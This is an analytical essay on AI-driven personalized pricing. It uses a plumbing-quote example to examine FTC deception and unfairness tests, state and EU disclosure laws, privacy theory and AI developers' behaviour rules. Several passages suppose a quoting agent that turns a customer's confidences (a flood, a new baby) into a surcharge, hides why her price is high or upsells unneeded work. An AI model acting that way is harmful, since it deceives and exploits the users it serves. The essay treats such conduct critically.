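US federal law forbids sellers from lying about prices and sometimes requires them to disclose the truth without being asked. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, with separate three-part tests for unfairness and deception. The table applies both tests to Chloe's $1,000 quote, assuming the agent gives no explanation and the going rate is $600.

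| Test | What the FTC must show | Chloe's quote |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead | The agent doesn't mention that it raised the price because of the flood |
| Deception | It would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances | Disputed, since it depends on what callers expect of plumbers |
| Deception | It is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision | Probably, since she might have called another firm or asked for less |
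| Unfairness | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury | She pays $400 more than the going rate |
| Unfairness | Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury | She can't avoid a surcharge she doesn't know about |
| Unfairness | Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it | Ana's discount doesn't depend on hiding Chloe's surcharge |

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone, so showing that the software had found the pattern without any employee noticing wouldn't help the firm.

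An invented "usual price" is an easy case. In a 1965 opinion against Colgate-Palmolive, which the FTC cites, the Supreme Court called it deceptive to pretend that a product normally sells for more and is now on special offer, even if the buyer gets his money's worth. So if the agent falsely tells Chloe that such repairs usually cost $1,200, the firm can't defend itself by showing that the repair was worth $1,000 to her.

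A seller's silence about a personal price is harder to judge, because it misleads only customers who wrongly assume the price isn't personal. The unfairness test can apply even if the seller misled nobody. The FTC argues that sellers could deliver any benefits of personal prices without hiding that the prices are personal. In effect, it compares secret personal prices with open ones rather than with uniform prices, so it can object to the secrecy without settling whether personal prices leave customers better or worse off as a group.

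### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC applied these tests to personalized pricing in a statement it proposed on 19 August 2026, by a vote of 2 to 0. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, had objected as a commissioner to publishing its 2025 study of pricing tools. He said the FTC has no legal authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. The statement wouldn't bind anyone, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law or rule.

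Under the proposal, a seller should disclose personalized pricing where consumers reasonably expect prices not to vary with their personal data. The FTC thinks people expect this of prices on a supermarket shelf or a website's product page, but not of insurance or credit, where the price has to reflect the customer's risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) considers the FTC's theory strongest where shoppers customarily expect the same price as others in a similar position.

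Callers expect the price of a pipe repair to be more personal than that of a carton of milk but less personal than that of an insurance policy. They expect it to vary with the pipe, the distance and the hour. The firm could argue that they also expect a tradesperson to size them up, as the car repair shops did with callers who mentioned a price. But a caller who expects a plumber to notice an expensive car in the drive may not expect software to compare her words with thousands of earlier calls.

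If the duty depends on what customers expect, those who already distrust a trade may get less protection than those who trust it, since it is harder to mislead people who expect the worst. The duty could also weaken as personal prices spread, because customers would come to expect them. Credit law avoids these problems. A lender that charges more because of a credit report must tell the borrower so and give the specific basis, whatever the borrower expected.

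Where the duty applies, the seller should disclose that the price is personal, its basis and the types of data used. In the FTC's example of an adequate notice, the seller tells customers that the price reflects their estimated willingness to pay, based on their past purchases from the same retailer through the same account. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead them. The phrase comes from a 1937 Supreme Court case about sellers who told people they had been specially selected to receive free books if they paid a "reduced price" for a loose-leaf updating service.

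Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the FTC doesn't prescribe how sellers should deliver the notice, and advises them to cover the practice at least in their privacy policies and other consumer-facing disclosures. But the FTC wants the notice to be clear and conspicuous, and a privacy policy is neither to a customer making an urgent phone call. A quoting agent probably needs to give the notice during the conversation, before the customer accepts.

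The FTC expects informed customers to protect themselves by browsing privately, using a virtual private network, choosing another retailer or not buying. The first two suggestions suit web shops but don't help Chloe, because her most revealing data is what she told the agent about her hall. The FTC also doesn't define "personal data", and critics found the same gap in Delta's denial.

In a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether some personalized prices are unfair even when the seller fully discloses them. Under its own test, some might be. If the firm told Chloe everything and still charged her $1,000, she would still pay $400 more than the going rate, and she might be no better able to avoid it while the water was rising. The firm would answer that she was $100 better off than without a repair. That defense depends on the law measuring her injury against having no deal rather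 than against paying a fair price.

The FTC (2026) extended the comment period by a week, to 25 September. It had not issued a final version by early December.

### What the commenters want changed

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the FTC to withdraw the proposal because the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). The FTC admits that the extent of personalized pricing isn't well understood. The lack of evidence is a reasonable argument against a sweeping ban but a weaker one against disclosure, since the evidence is missing partly because sellers don't have to disclose what they do.

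MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026) reports that advertising groups complained the proposal "will create confusion and uncertainty". The complaint seems right for trades like plumbing, because a firm can't easily tell what its callers reasonably expect.

*The FTC's Personalized Pricing Disclosures Would Cost Consumers Their Discounts* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, describes a hypothetical diner that has to print a warning that it has adjusted a price for seniors after analysing their income and shopping. The example is weak because a diner that posts its senior discount has already told everybody who gets it and why. The worry that disclosures would make customers lose discounts makes more sense for Ana. If an alarming notice appears next to her $450 quote, she may assume the firm is cheating her and turn down a good price.

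Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) gives lukewarm support to guidance of this kind. It points out that data will never reveal precisely the most a customer would pay, and that competition restrains prices. Someone buying milk sees the price before paying and may know several nearby shops that sell the same milk. A disclosure helps that customer less than it would help someone paying for a repair, who has nothing to compare the price with.

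The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a privacy think tank, has addressed personalized pricing in an FTC proceeding on food-delivery fees rather than in response to the August statement. *FPF Submits Comments in Response to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) draws on FPF's report on best practices for using personal data in pricing, which it wrote in consultation with leading retailers.

Consumer groups generally welcome the proposal and want it to go further. Truth in Advertising, a nonprofit that monitors misleading advertising, commented together with 26 other groups and several law school organizations (Truth in Advertising, *FTC Algorithmic Pricing Comments*, 2026). The coalition argues that disclosure sometimes isn't enough, using the FTC's own example of a ride to a medical facility (Truth in Advertising, *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line*, 2026).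 A passenger who has no time to find another car gains little from learning why the fare is high.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other groups want the FTC to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice, which would help where a notice doesn't. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls for limits on harmful uses of data and for real customer control over how sellers use data to set prices.

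Some groups had already asked the FTC for a binding rule, which would be stronger than a policy statement. In February, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) published a joint comment supporting a petition for a rule on disclosing personalized algorithmic prices. A binding rule matters because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly breaks a rule.

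### Enforcement so far

The best-known case about changing prices in an app predates the FTC's proposal. In 2019 the Minneapolis television station KARE 11 found that Target's app listed a Samsung television at $499.99 when the reporter was away from the store and at $599.99 in the store's car park. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a suit in which California district attorneys accused it of false advertising and unfair competition.

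The app needed only the phone's location, and everyone in the car park may have seen the same price. But a shopper who has already made the trip is less likely to go elsewhere, so location still indicates something about willingness to pay. The FTC's hypothetical about a shopper in a retailer's car park closely resembles this case. A notice would have been useful, because the shopper could have checked the price at home or asked the cashier for it.

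Target is also one of nine companies that the FTC ordered on 28 October 2026 to describe the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set or adjust prices. The others are Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The ride-hailing and delivery companies must also describe how they set workers' pay. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order, so the first answers are due around 12 December. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

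Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that Ferguson's stated reason for the FTC's study is that consumers deserve to know if companies use their data to find the highest price they would pay. Consumers may learn from the study whether companies do this, but a particular customer won't learn from it whether a company did it to her. A disclosure at the time of sale is meant to give her that information.

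State officials have asked similar questions. In 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, demanded answers from Instacart about its algorithmic pricing. In January of that year, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels about their use of personal data to set prices.

Private lawsuits may follow any final FTC statement. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that many state consumer laws borrow their definition of an unfair or deceptive practice from Section 5, and that consumers can usually sue under those laws. So even a nonbinding statement could influence suits like the class action against Delta. Proof would still be difficult, because a customer has to discover a secret price before suing over it.

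### New York's sentence and Europe's rule

New York already requires disclosure in almost every trade. Under the state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, a seller that sets a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data must show, near the price, the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The act exempts insurers, some financial firms, certain subscription discounts, and ride-hailing fares that use location only to calculate the trip's distance and duration.

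The National Retail Federation sued over the law in July 2025. It argued that New York was violating the First Amendment by forcing shops to display a misleading and ominous message, even next to discounts. American courts often let states require purely factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. Judge Jed Rakoff applied that lenient standard and dismissed the suit in October, and the law took effect in November.

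Even when the sentence is true, customers may learn very little from it. Ana would see it next to $450 and Chloe next to $1,000. Neither could tell from it which data the seller used, whether her price was higher or lower than usual, or whether the algorithm estimated the most she would pay or just looked up her loyalty discount. If most prices in the state carried the same sentence, a customer would have no more reason to worry about one price than another.

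Connecticut's separate disclosure rule will require a notice at the point of sale, according to Lent and colleagues.

A similar duty has applied in the European Union since 28 May 2022. A business that sells online, by phone or away from its premises must tell consumers before they commit if it personalized the price through automated decision-making. This rule would cover Chloe's quote if she lived in Dublin. An explanatory passage in the directive excludes dynamic pricing that doesn't use personal data. Airlines and ride-hailing companies are largely exempt because most of the underlying directive doesn't cover passenger transport.

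European law requires sellers to disclose that a price is personalized, but this provision doesn't require them to disclose the data or reasoning behind it. Authorities have sometimes obtained more detail. After Dutch and Swedish consumer authorities investigated Tinder, the dating app promised in 2024 to tell users that it personalizes discounts automatically and why it offers them, for instance because a user hadn't wanted the premium service at the standard price.

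Buyers in the EU can usually cancel a contract made at a distance within 14 days, which can give them time to act on a notice. This right doesn't cover urgent repairs when the customer has asked the trader to visit. The exception is sensible because a completed repair can't be returned, but it means that Chloe has to act on the notice while the hall is flooding.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that could change these rules. Its 2025 consultation on the act covered personalized pricing, along with manipulative and addictive design. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

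### Do customers notice, understand and act?

Customers hardly ever read a notice they have to open. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites and reported in 2014 that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. In an experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Nearly all missed the clause.

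A sentence next to the price is much harder to miss, so it matters more whether people understand and use it. In OECD laboratory experiments in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021, people shopped online with or without notices about personalized prices. The notices only slightly improved people's ability to recognize and understand personalized pricing, and had no significant effect on what they bought.

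People in a laboratory have less reason to leave a shop than people spending a month's savings. Still, the result casts doubt on the FTC's idea that informed customers will take steps to avoid higher prices, and some doubt on the industry's fear that notices will scare people away from discounts. If customers mostly ignore notices, Chloe will still pay her surcharge and Ana will still get her discount.

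The content of a notice can still affect how fair a price seems. The FTC cites an experiment by Anna Priester and colleagues in which people thought prices set for individuals using personal information were less fair than prices set for broader groups. A firm that truthfully tells customers that their price is personal may therefore annoy them without changing what they do, which gives it a reason to prefer vague wording.

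Disclosure can also change how the person making it behaves. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A plumbing firm that has told Chloe her price is personal might similarly feel freer to raise it.

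### Three messages to Chloe

How much a notice helps depends a lot on its wording. In this example, the agent quotes Chloe $1,000, while most of the firm's other customers pay about $600. Here are three notices it might send with her quote.

| Message | What Chloe learns | What it lets her do |
|---|---|---|
| "Good news! We have an exclusive price for you today: $1,000." | Almost nothing, and she may wrongly think she is getting a discount | Accept or refuse, as she could anyway |
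| "$1,000. This price is personal to you. It reflects our estimate of the most you would pay, which we made from what you told us in this conversation." | That the price is personal, the basis for it and the type of data | Suspect a high price, bargain, call someone else, or say less next time |
| "$1,000. Most customers pay about $600 for this job. We are asking you for more because your hall is flooding and we doubt you have time to call anyone else. The flood doesn't add to our costs." | How much extra she is paying, and why | Ask for $600, correct a mistake, or report the firm |

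The "exclusive price" message is close to the "specially selected" price that the FTC warns about. It might be literally true, since nobody else is paying $1,000. But it could make Chloe less likely to call another plumber, so she might do better with no message.

The middle message covers the three things the FTC wants customers to know and is more informative than New York's sentence. But Chloe still can't tell from it whether she is paying more or less than other people. The same message would be just as accurate if the firm sent it to Ana with her $450 quote. Ana might then look for another plumber, find only quotes of $600 and end up without a repair. A notice that includes the usual price would warn Chloe and reassure Ana.

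No profit-seeking firm would voluntarily send Chloe the third message, because she would ask for the $600 price. But the firm could readily tell Ana, "Most customers pay $600, but you said you couldn't go above $500, so we can do it for $450." This suggests a rough moral test, which Ana's discount passes and Chloe's surcharge fails: whether the firm would still charge the price if it had to tell the customer the real reason for it.

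The test can be too strict. A firm might want to hide Ana's discount from Ben because he would ask for it too, but that doesn't make the discount unfair to Ana. Bargainers can also honestly keep their limits private, so Ben needn't reveal that he would pay up to $800, nor the firm that it would accept $450. The third message is different because it explains a price that the firm has already chosen using Chloe's own words, and withholding the explanation helps the firm mainly because she doesn't suspect how the price was set.

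### When the customer can't really refuse

Suppose Chloe gets the middle message and wonders whether to call another plumber. As before, calling would take half an hour and the water would do another $150 of damage. Let *q* be the chance, in her view, that another firm would charge $600, and suppose that otherwise she would end up paying $1,000 anyway. Calling saves her money on average if

*q* × $400 > $150

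so she should call if she thinks the chance is above 37.5%. If she would have put it at 20% without the message and puts it at 50% with it, the message changes her decision and saves her $50 on average. If she has a bucket and the delay does only $20 of damage, she should call even if the chance is just above 5%.

If the water would do $500 of damage in that half hour, she should accept the $1,000 quote even if she is certain another firm would charge $600. Knowing about the surcharge doesn't help her avoid it. The third message might still help, because it gives her a figure to bargain with, but the firm knows she would lose money by going elsewhere.

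Rich Chloe, whose pipe drips into a bucket in the garage, seems to have little to complain about if she knows that most customers pay $600, has a week to call around and still chooses to pay $1,000 because she can't be bothered. Desperate Chloe could receive the same message and give the same answer, but her agreement doesn't mean the same thing, because knowing what most customers pay doesn't relieve the pressure on her to accept. Disclosure alone therefore can't answer the charge of exploitation.

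Refusing a quote also does little for the customer if every plumber in town personalizes prices. Suppose the next firm would quote Chloe $980. She would then save at most $20 by calling, which isn't worth even a small delay, whether or not she is told that the first price is personal. Each firm could truthfully say that she was free to go elsewhere, even though all of them charged her extra for the same flood. A customer who objected to personal prices on principle could avoid them only by leaving the leak unrepaired.

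One remedy is to let customers refuse the personal price without refusing the repair. The firm would have to offer a standard price to anyone who asked, and the agent would mention it with every personal quote. If the standard price were $800, Chloe would take it and save $200 on her $1,000 quote, while Ana would keep her $450 price.

But the firm could make this choice worthless by raising the standard price to $1,100, much as it could get around a surcharge ban by inflating its list price. The choice would protect Chloe only if something kept the standard price down, such as a rule that the firm must charge it to most of its customers.

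## Using what the customer said in order to get help

Suppose competition does keep the firm's prices within the normal range, about $540 to $690 for Chloe's repair. The firm usually charges $600. Its agent asks Chloe what happened so it can send the right equipment, she mentions the water in her hall, and it quotes her $680 because of the water. Other good plumbers charge about as much, so the price isn't excessive. Chloe might still object that she mentioned the water to get help and the firm used it to charge her more.

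This differs from the complaint about exploiting need. Imagine that Chloe mentions only the pipe, but one of the firm's plumbers happens to walk past, sees water running out under her door and tells the office, which quotes her $680. Someone who objects to charging more for need will object equally to both quotes. But only in the first case did the firm get the information by offering to help. The argument against the first quote runs like this:

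1. Chloe tells the agent about the flood so that the firm can repair the pipe, and the agent asked her for that reason.
2. If you accept information that someone gives you for one purpose, you shouldn't use it against them for another purpose without their agreement.
3. Raising Chloe's price because of the flood does nothing for the repair, and costs her $80 that she would have kept by saying nothing.
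4. So the firm shouldn't raise her price because of the flood, even to $680.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A theory of privacy and a rule of European data law both support something like it.

### Information and the setting it came from

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the norms of the setting in which someone gives information still apply when it is passed on. A doctor who told an employer about a patient's drinking problem would violate the patient's privacy, even though the patient had already told the doctor. Nissenbaum calls respect for such norms *contextual integrity*. The norms depend on who the information is about, who passes it to whom, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Chloe told a repair firm about the state of her house on the understanding that the firm would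 use the information to help with the repair.

The theory doesn't fit Chloe's case perfectly, because it is mainly about where information goes, and here the information never leaves the firm. Nissenbaum thought Amazon departed little from existing norms when it used customers' purchase records to market to them. A defender of the firm could say the same about prices, but a customer can ignore a book recommendation, whereas Chloe has to pay the higher price to get her repair. Information can also go where it shouldn't within one organisation. A patient who mentions an inheritance to a nurse wouldn't expect the billing office to charge more because of it.

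Nissenbaum allows a new practice to replace an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Setting prices based on what customers confide could easily make repairs go worse. Suppose customers learn that the firm charges $1,000 if they mention a flood and $600 if they don't. Chloe doesn't mention hers, so the plumber arrives without a pump and loses an hour fetching one. The delay does $300 of damage to her house and costs the firm $100. Chloe still saves $100, because the price and the damage come to $900, but the delay has cost her and the firm $400 in total. If the firm ignored the flood when setting the price, she would mention it and avoid the delay. However, this gives the firm a reason to avoid pricing this way only if customers suspect it, because otherwise they will keep telling the firm everything.

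Under the *purpose limitation* rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. If the person hasn't consented to a new use, the organisation must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, its relationship with the person when it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use would affect the person, and any safeguards. Most of these factors count against the firm, because Chloe was asking for urgent help and the new use makes her pay more for it.

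The firm could argue with some justification that pricing was the original purpose, because she described the flood to get a quote and expects the agent to use her description to work out what the job involves. But estimating the most she would pay is a different purpose, and a notice that the firm uses her data "to prepare your quote" hardly makes that purpose explicit. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Poort argued in 2017 that the law requires companies to tell customers if they use personal data to personalize prices.

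If the firm stated this purpose openly, purpose limitation alone might not prohibit it, though the GDPR would still require a lawful basis and fair treatment. A notice is a weaker answer to the moral argument, because Chloe could read it and keep quiet about her finances, but she would still have to explain what had happened to the pipe to get help.

### Which facts bear on the job

One way to respect the purpose of the conversation is to follow a *cost-only rule*, which lets a fact change the quote by no more than it changes the firm's cost of doing the job.

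Chloe says that the pipe under the stairs has burst. The agent asks how large the hall is, and she says it is about 12 square metres and under water. The agent offers her a visit tomorrow, but she needs the repair done by six today because her partner is bringing their new baby home from hospital. She hasn't called anyone else. When the agent asks how she would like to pay, she says by card, and adds that she got a bonus on Friday.

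| What Chloe says | Effect on the firm's cost | May it raise the quote? |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe under the stairs has burst | Determines the parts and hours | Yes |
| The hall floor is 12 square metres and under water | A larger floor takes longer to pump and dry | Yes, for the extra work |
| The repair has to be done by six | None if a plumber is free, but otherwise the firm loses another job | Only if it loses the other job |
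| A new baby is coming home | None | No |
| She hasn't called anyone else | None | No |
| She has just had a bonus | None | No |

At the firm's daytime rates, the repair alone comes to $600. If pumping and drying take an extra hour, that adds $120, and if the firm gives up a job that would have earned it $150, it may add that too. The cost-only rule then allows a quote of $870. If the agent quotes $1,000, it has added the other $130 because of the baby, the bonus or Chloe's failure to call anyone else. She would struggle to spot this without an itemized bill.

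Other facts are harder to sort because they bear on both the cost of the job and how much the customer would pay. From Chloe's address, the firm can work out how far the plumber must drive and roughly how rich her neighbours are. If she says that another plumber repaired the same pipe last month, the job may be trickier, and she may also be desperate to have it done properly. If an insurer is paying, there may be more paperwork, but the customer also cares less about the price. The rule would let the firm charge for the driving, the harder job and the paperwork, but the firm could easily exaggerate each of them.

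Statistics make the line even harder to draw. Suppose the firm's records show that customers with new babies call back more often, and that these extra calls cost it an average of $15 per customer. A strict cost-only rule would let the firm add $15 to Chloe's bill. But her original complaint would still apply, because she mentioned the baby to explain a deadline and the firm used it to charge her more. A firm with enough records could probably find some small cost associated with almost anything a customer says.

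The cost-only rule is also too strict in one way. Suppose Ana tells the agent that she can't go above $500. Her limit doesn't affect the cost of her repair, so the rule would forbid the agent to lower her quote to $450, even though she mentioned the limit to get a lower price. Under the argument about confidences, only uses that go against the customer are wrong, so the agent may give her the discount. The argument also allows haggling. If Ben offers $600, he is bargaining, and he can't complain when the firm treats his offer that way. He could complain if the agent had asked for his budget "so that I can suggest the right repair" and then quoted him all of it.

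We can tell whether a firm has used a customer's words against her by asking what it would have quoted if she had described only the job. This lets us detect a surcharge even when the firm disguises it as a withheld discount, since Chloe would have paid $600 if she hadn't mentioned the flood.

Deleting her personal remarks before setting the price may not be enough. In Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment, the way customers shopped revealed their limits almost as well as the full conversation did. The firm could instead have one program fill in a job sheet with the pipe, the hours and the distance, and give the pricing program only that sheet.

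### Is a salesperson expected to keep confidences?

Defenders of the firm might reply that everyone knows a salesperson isn't their friend. A buyer who tells a car dealer about his bonus has made a mistake, but few people would say the dealer betrayed him by driving a harder bargain. On this view, the norms of buying and selling already allow each side to use whatever the other lets slip, so the second premise doesn't apply to commerce.

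The reply is more convincing about the bonus than about the flood, because the car buyer could have bought the car without mentioning his money. Chloe can't get a sensible repair without describing the damage, so the advice to be careful what you tell a salesperson is of little use to her. Customers also don't treat every business as an opponent. People tell a pharmacist about their symptoms, though the pharmacist sells medicine, and would be shocked to be charged more for cough syrup because their cough was worse.

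The agent's manner matters too. Suppose it says, "I'm so sorry. Tell me everything that's going on and I'll find the best option for you." Chloe may know that she is talking to a plumbing firm's software and still believe that it is trying to help. The firm chose those words and gets more information because customers believe them, so it can't fairly say that no sensible person would have believed them. An agent that began with "I work for the firm and I'll be negotiating the price with you" would have a better claim to use what it heard, at least about the bonus.

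The reply is weakest for a general assistant that both recommends products and sells them. Someone may have spent months asking the same assistant about debts, a difficult pregnancy or a failing marriage, with no reason to be wary because nobody was selling anything. If the assistant later used what it remembered to quote a price for a cot or a repair, the customer could have guarded against this only by being careful about what they said months before the sale came up.

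Companies already use such conversations commercially in other ways. In a test of advertising in ChatGPT, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. The company says that it labels ads clearly, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that users can avoid them by paying or by accepting fewer free messages. Matching ads this way doesn't personalize prices, but it could help a seller do so. If a plumber's ad appeared only in conversations about burst pipes, the plumber would know roughly why a customer had clicked on it, even without seeing the conversation, and could quote accordingly.

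### Duties of brokers, lawyers and other advisers

The law has long treated some people who receive confidences differently from ordinary sellers. An agent in the legal sense, such as a broker acting for a client, owes the client loyalty and may not use the client's confidential information for the agent's own benefit. If a house buyer tells his broker that he could pay up to $500,000, she may not tell the seller.

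Buyers can lose money when they misunderstand whom a broker works for. For much of the twentieth century, the broker who showed an American buyer houses usually worked, legally, for the seller. In a 1983 report, the FTC found that most of these buyers thought the broker represented them. A buyer might therefore tell the broker the most he would pay, and the broker had a duty to tell the seller. States responded by making brokers disclose whom they represent, and many buyers now have their own broker. A friendly AI shopping assistant could easily cause the same confusion.

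Lawyers have the rule closest to the argument about Chloe. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules*, a lawyer may not use information about a client's case to the client's disadvantage without informed consent. A lawyer can break this rule without telling anyone else the information, so the rule avoids the difficulty with Nissenbaum's theory. Similar protection covers people who consult a lawyer but never hire one, and they are in much the same position as a customer waiting for a quote. Yet the rule on fees lets lawyers consider how much is at stake, which they usually learn from the client, so even lawyers may let some of what a client tells them affect the bill.

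American stockbrokers both recommend products and sell them, as a general assistant might. Since 2020, when they recommend an investment to an ordinary investor, they have had to act in that investor's best interest and not put their own first, though they can still earn commission. A similar rule could require an assistant to recommend the plumber who suited Chloe best, even if another plumber paid the assistant more.

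The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as *information fiduciaries*, with duties of loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if it makes its money by exploiting their data, and that its directors also owe duties to shareholders.

Their objection is strong against requiring full loyalty in pricing. A plumbing firm that put Chloe's interests first would charge her as little as it could afford to, and no one expects that of a plumber. But the firm could set its price without using what she said, charge her its usual $600 and make its usual profit. It could also bargain with her, as long as it didn't use information it got by offering to help.

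### What AI developers' rules say

Few firms will build their own language model, so a quoting agent will often run on a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies publish rules for how their models should behave when a business's wishes conflict with those of the person using the product.

Anthropic sets out the rules for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution, which Fortune (2026) covered as new in January. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith call a business that builds on Claude an operator and the person who talks to it a user. In the plumbing example, the firm is the operator and Chloe is the user. Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Operators may limit or adjust the help Claude gives, but they "should not actively direct Claude to work against users'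 basic interests".

Whether this forbids Chloe's surcharge depends on what counts as a basic interest. Paying an extra $80 probably doesn't affect one, but paying an extra $400 might for someone with $2,200 for the month. The firm could also call a higher price a legitimate business aim, since businesses normally try to earn more.

Some of the constitution's more specific rules are clearer. Claude may not invent urgency or exploit emotions to manipulate users against their interests, even if the operator wants it to. The agent couldn't frighten Chloe about her baby to make her accept $1,000. It couldn't tell her that $1,000 was the standard price either, because Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone. It also shouldn't help an operator break consumer-protection law, so the same instruction might be acceptable in one state and forbidden in another.

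It is less clear whether Claude may stay silent about the reason for the price. Operators can't make Claude withhold information from users "in ways that damage their interests", and Chloe would benefit from hearing that most customers pay $600. But she would also benefit from hearing the lowest price the firm would accept, and a rule requiring every seller's agent to reveal it would end bargaining.

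Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should be honest and considerate towards people it isn't acting for, such as the other party in a negotiation, but shouldn't represent their interests. A customer asking Claude for a quote is both a user it should help and the other party in negotiating the price.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the assistant from pursuing goals of its own, including "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In one example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan asks about upgrading and mentions that money is tight. The right answer compares the plans and says that the free one may be enough. The assistant should use what the user confided to save them money, which is the opposite of what the plumbing firm's agent does to Chloe.

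But this rule covers revenue for companies that provide language models, and a plumbing firm isn't one. The firm is what OpenAI calls a developer, and the model should follow a developer's instructions unless they conflict with higher rules, such as those against breaking the law. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market, but that competition does little to protect a customer who has time to call only one plumber.

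The *Model Spec* also tells the assistant not to mislead people, either by lying or by deliberately leaving out something important. By default, this would make it hard for an agent to hide from Chloe why her price was high. A developer can override the default with an explicit instruction, but OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its separate usage policies. OpenAI has revised the document since, most recently on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the model can do.

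OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize the model's responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue, but explains that the *Model Spec* covers the model, not the whole product. If a separate program calculates a price of $1,000 and the language model only passes it on, the model could follow every rule about its own behaviour while the product charged Chloe more because of her flood.

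Merchants that sell through ChatGPT have to follow other rules, OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, which were updated on 29 September 2026. A version online in June prohibited merchants from misrepresenting prices and from using "unclear or unfair terms, including hidden fees". A merchant that clearly displayed $1,000 wouldn't be misrepresenting its price or hiding a fee, so the question would be whether a price based on what a customer confided counts as an unfair term.

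The technical arrangements may matter more than the policies. TechInformed reports that merchants typically send OpenAI a daily list of their products and prices. A price on that list can't depend on a conversation that takes place after the list is sent. But since March, OpenAI has let merchants use their own checkouts, where they might show a different price.

### The dispute over Google's shopping protocol

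In January 2026, Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open-source set of standard commands that AI agents can use to find products, place orders and arrange payment. *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* notes that businesses can also use it to offer personalized shopping services. Google developed it with partners including Target and Walmart, according to The Sling's *The Harm to Consumers and Sellers from Universal Commerce Protocol*.

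Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, accused Google in a post of planning "personalized upselling", meaning that it would study what people said in their chats and use it "to overcharge you". The post had nearly 400,000 views within days, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of ‘surveillance pricing’* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the accusation, saying that Google would help retailers trick people into spending more.

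Search Engine Journal's *Google* traces the accusation to Google's published plans for the protocol, which list "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". Google replied that upselling means showing people premium products, not raising prices. It said it forbids merchants to show "prices on Google that are higher than what is reflected on their site". It also said that merchants can use its Direct Offers pilot to lower a price or add a benefit such as free shipping, but that the pilot "cannot be used to raise prices". A spokesperson said that Google's Business Agent, a separate tool for retailers, can't change their prices based on data about individual users.

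These are firmer commitments on price than the passages quoted from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Owens's claim about overcharging went further than the wording in Google's plans. But Google's ceiling is the price on the merchant's own site, so it does little to protect customers if the retailer personalizes prices there too or inflates its list price. A shop could also still withhold a discount because of what a customer had said.

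Google's answer also leaves open what an assistant may recommend. Suppose a patch on Chloe's pipe costs $600 and a complete replacement costs $1,000 for every customer. If the old pipe is likely to burst again, an agent that suggests the replacement after hearing about her baby is using what she said to help her. But if the patch would last for years and the agent suggests the replacement because new parents rarely refuse, it is using what she said to sell her $400 of work she doesn't need. Neither Google's ceiling nor a cost-only rule would catch this, because the replacement does cost more. Chloe would have to know a lot about pipes to notice.

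## When some groups are quoted higher prices

An agent might raise its repair quotes for callers who mention a new baby, as Chloe did. If women mention one more often than men do, the agent will charge women more on average, even if it never learns a caller's sex. Mentioning a baby is then a *proxy*, a permitted piece of information that stands in for a trait such as race, sex or disability.

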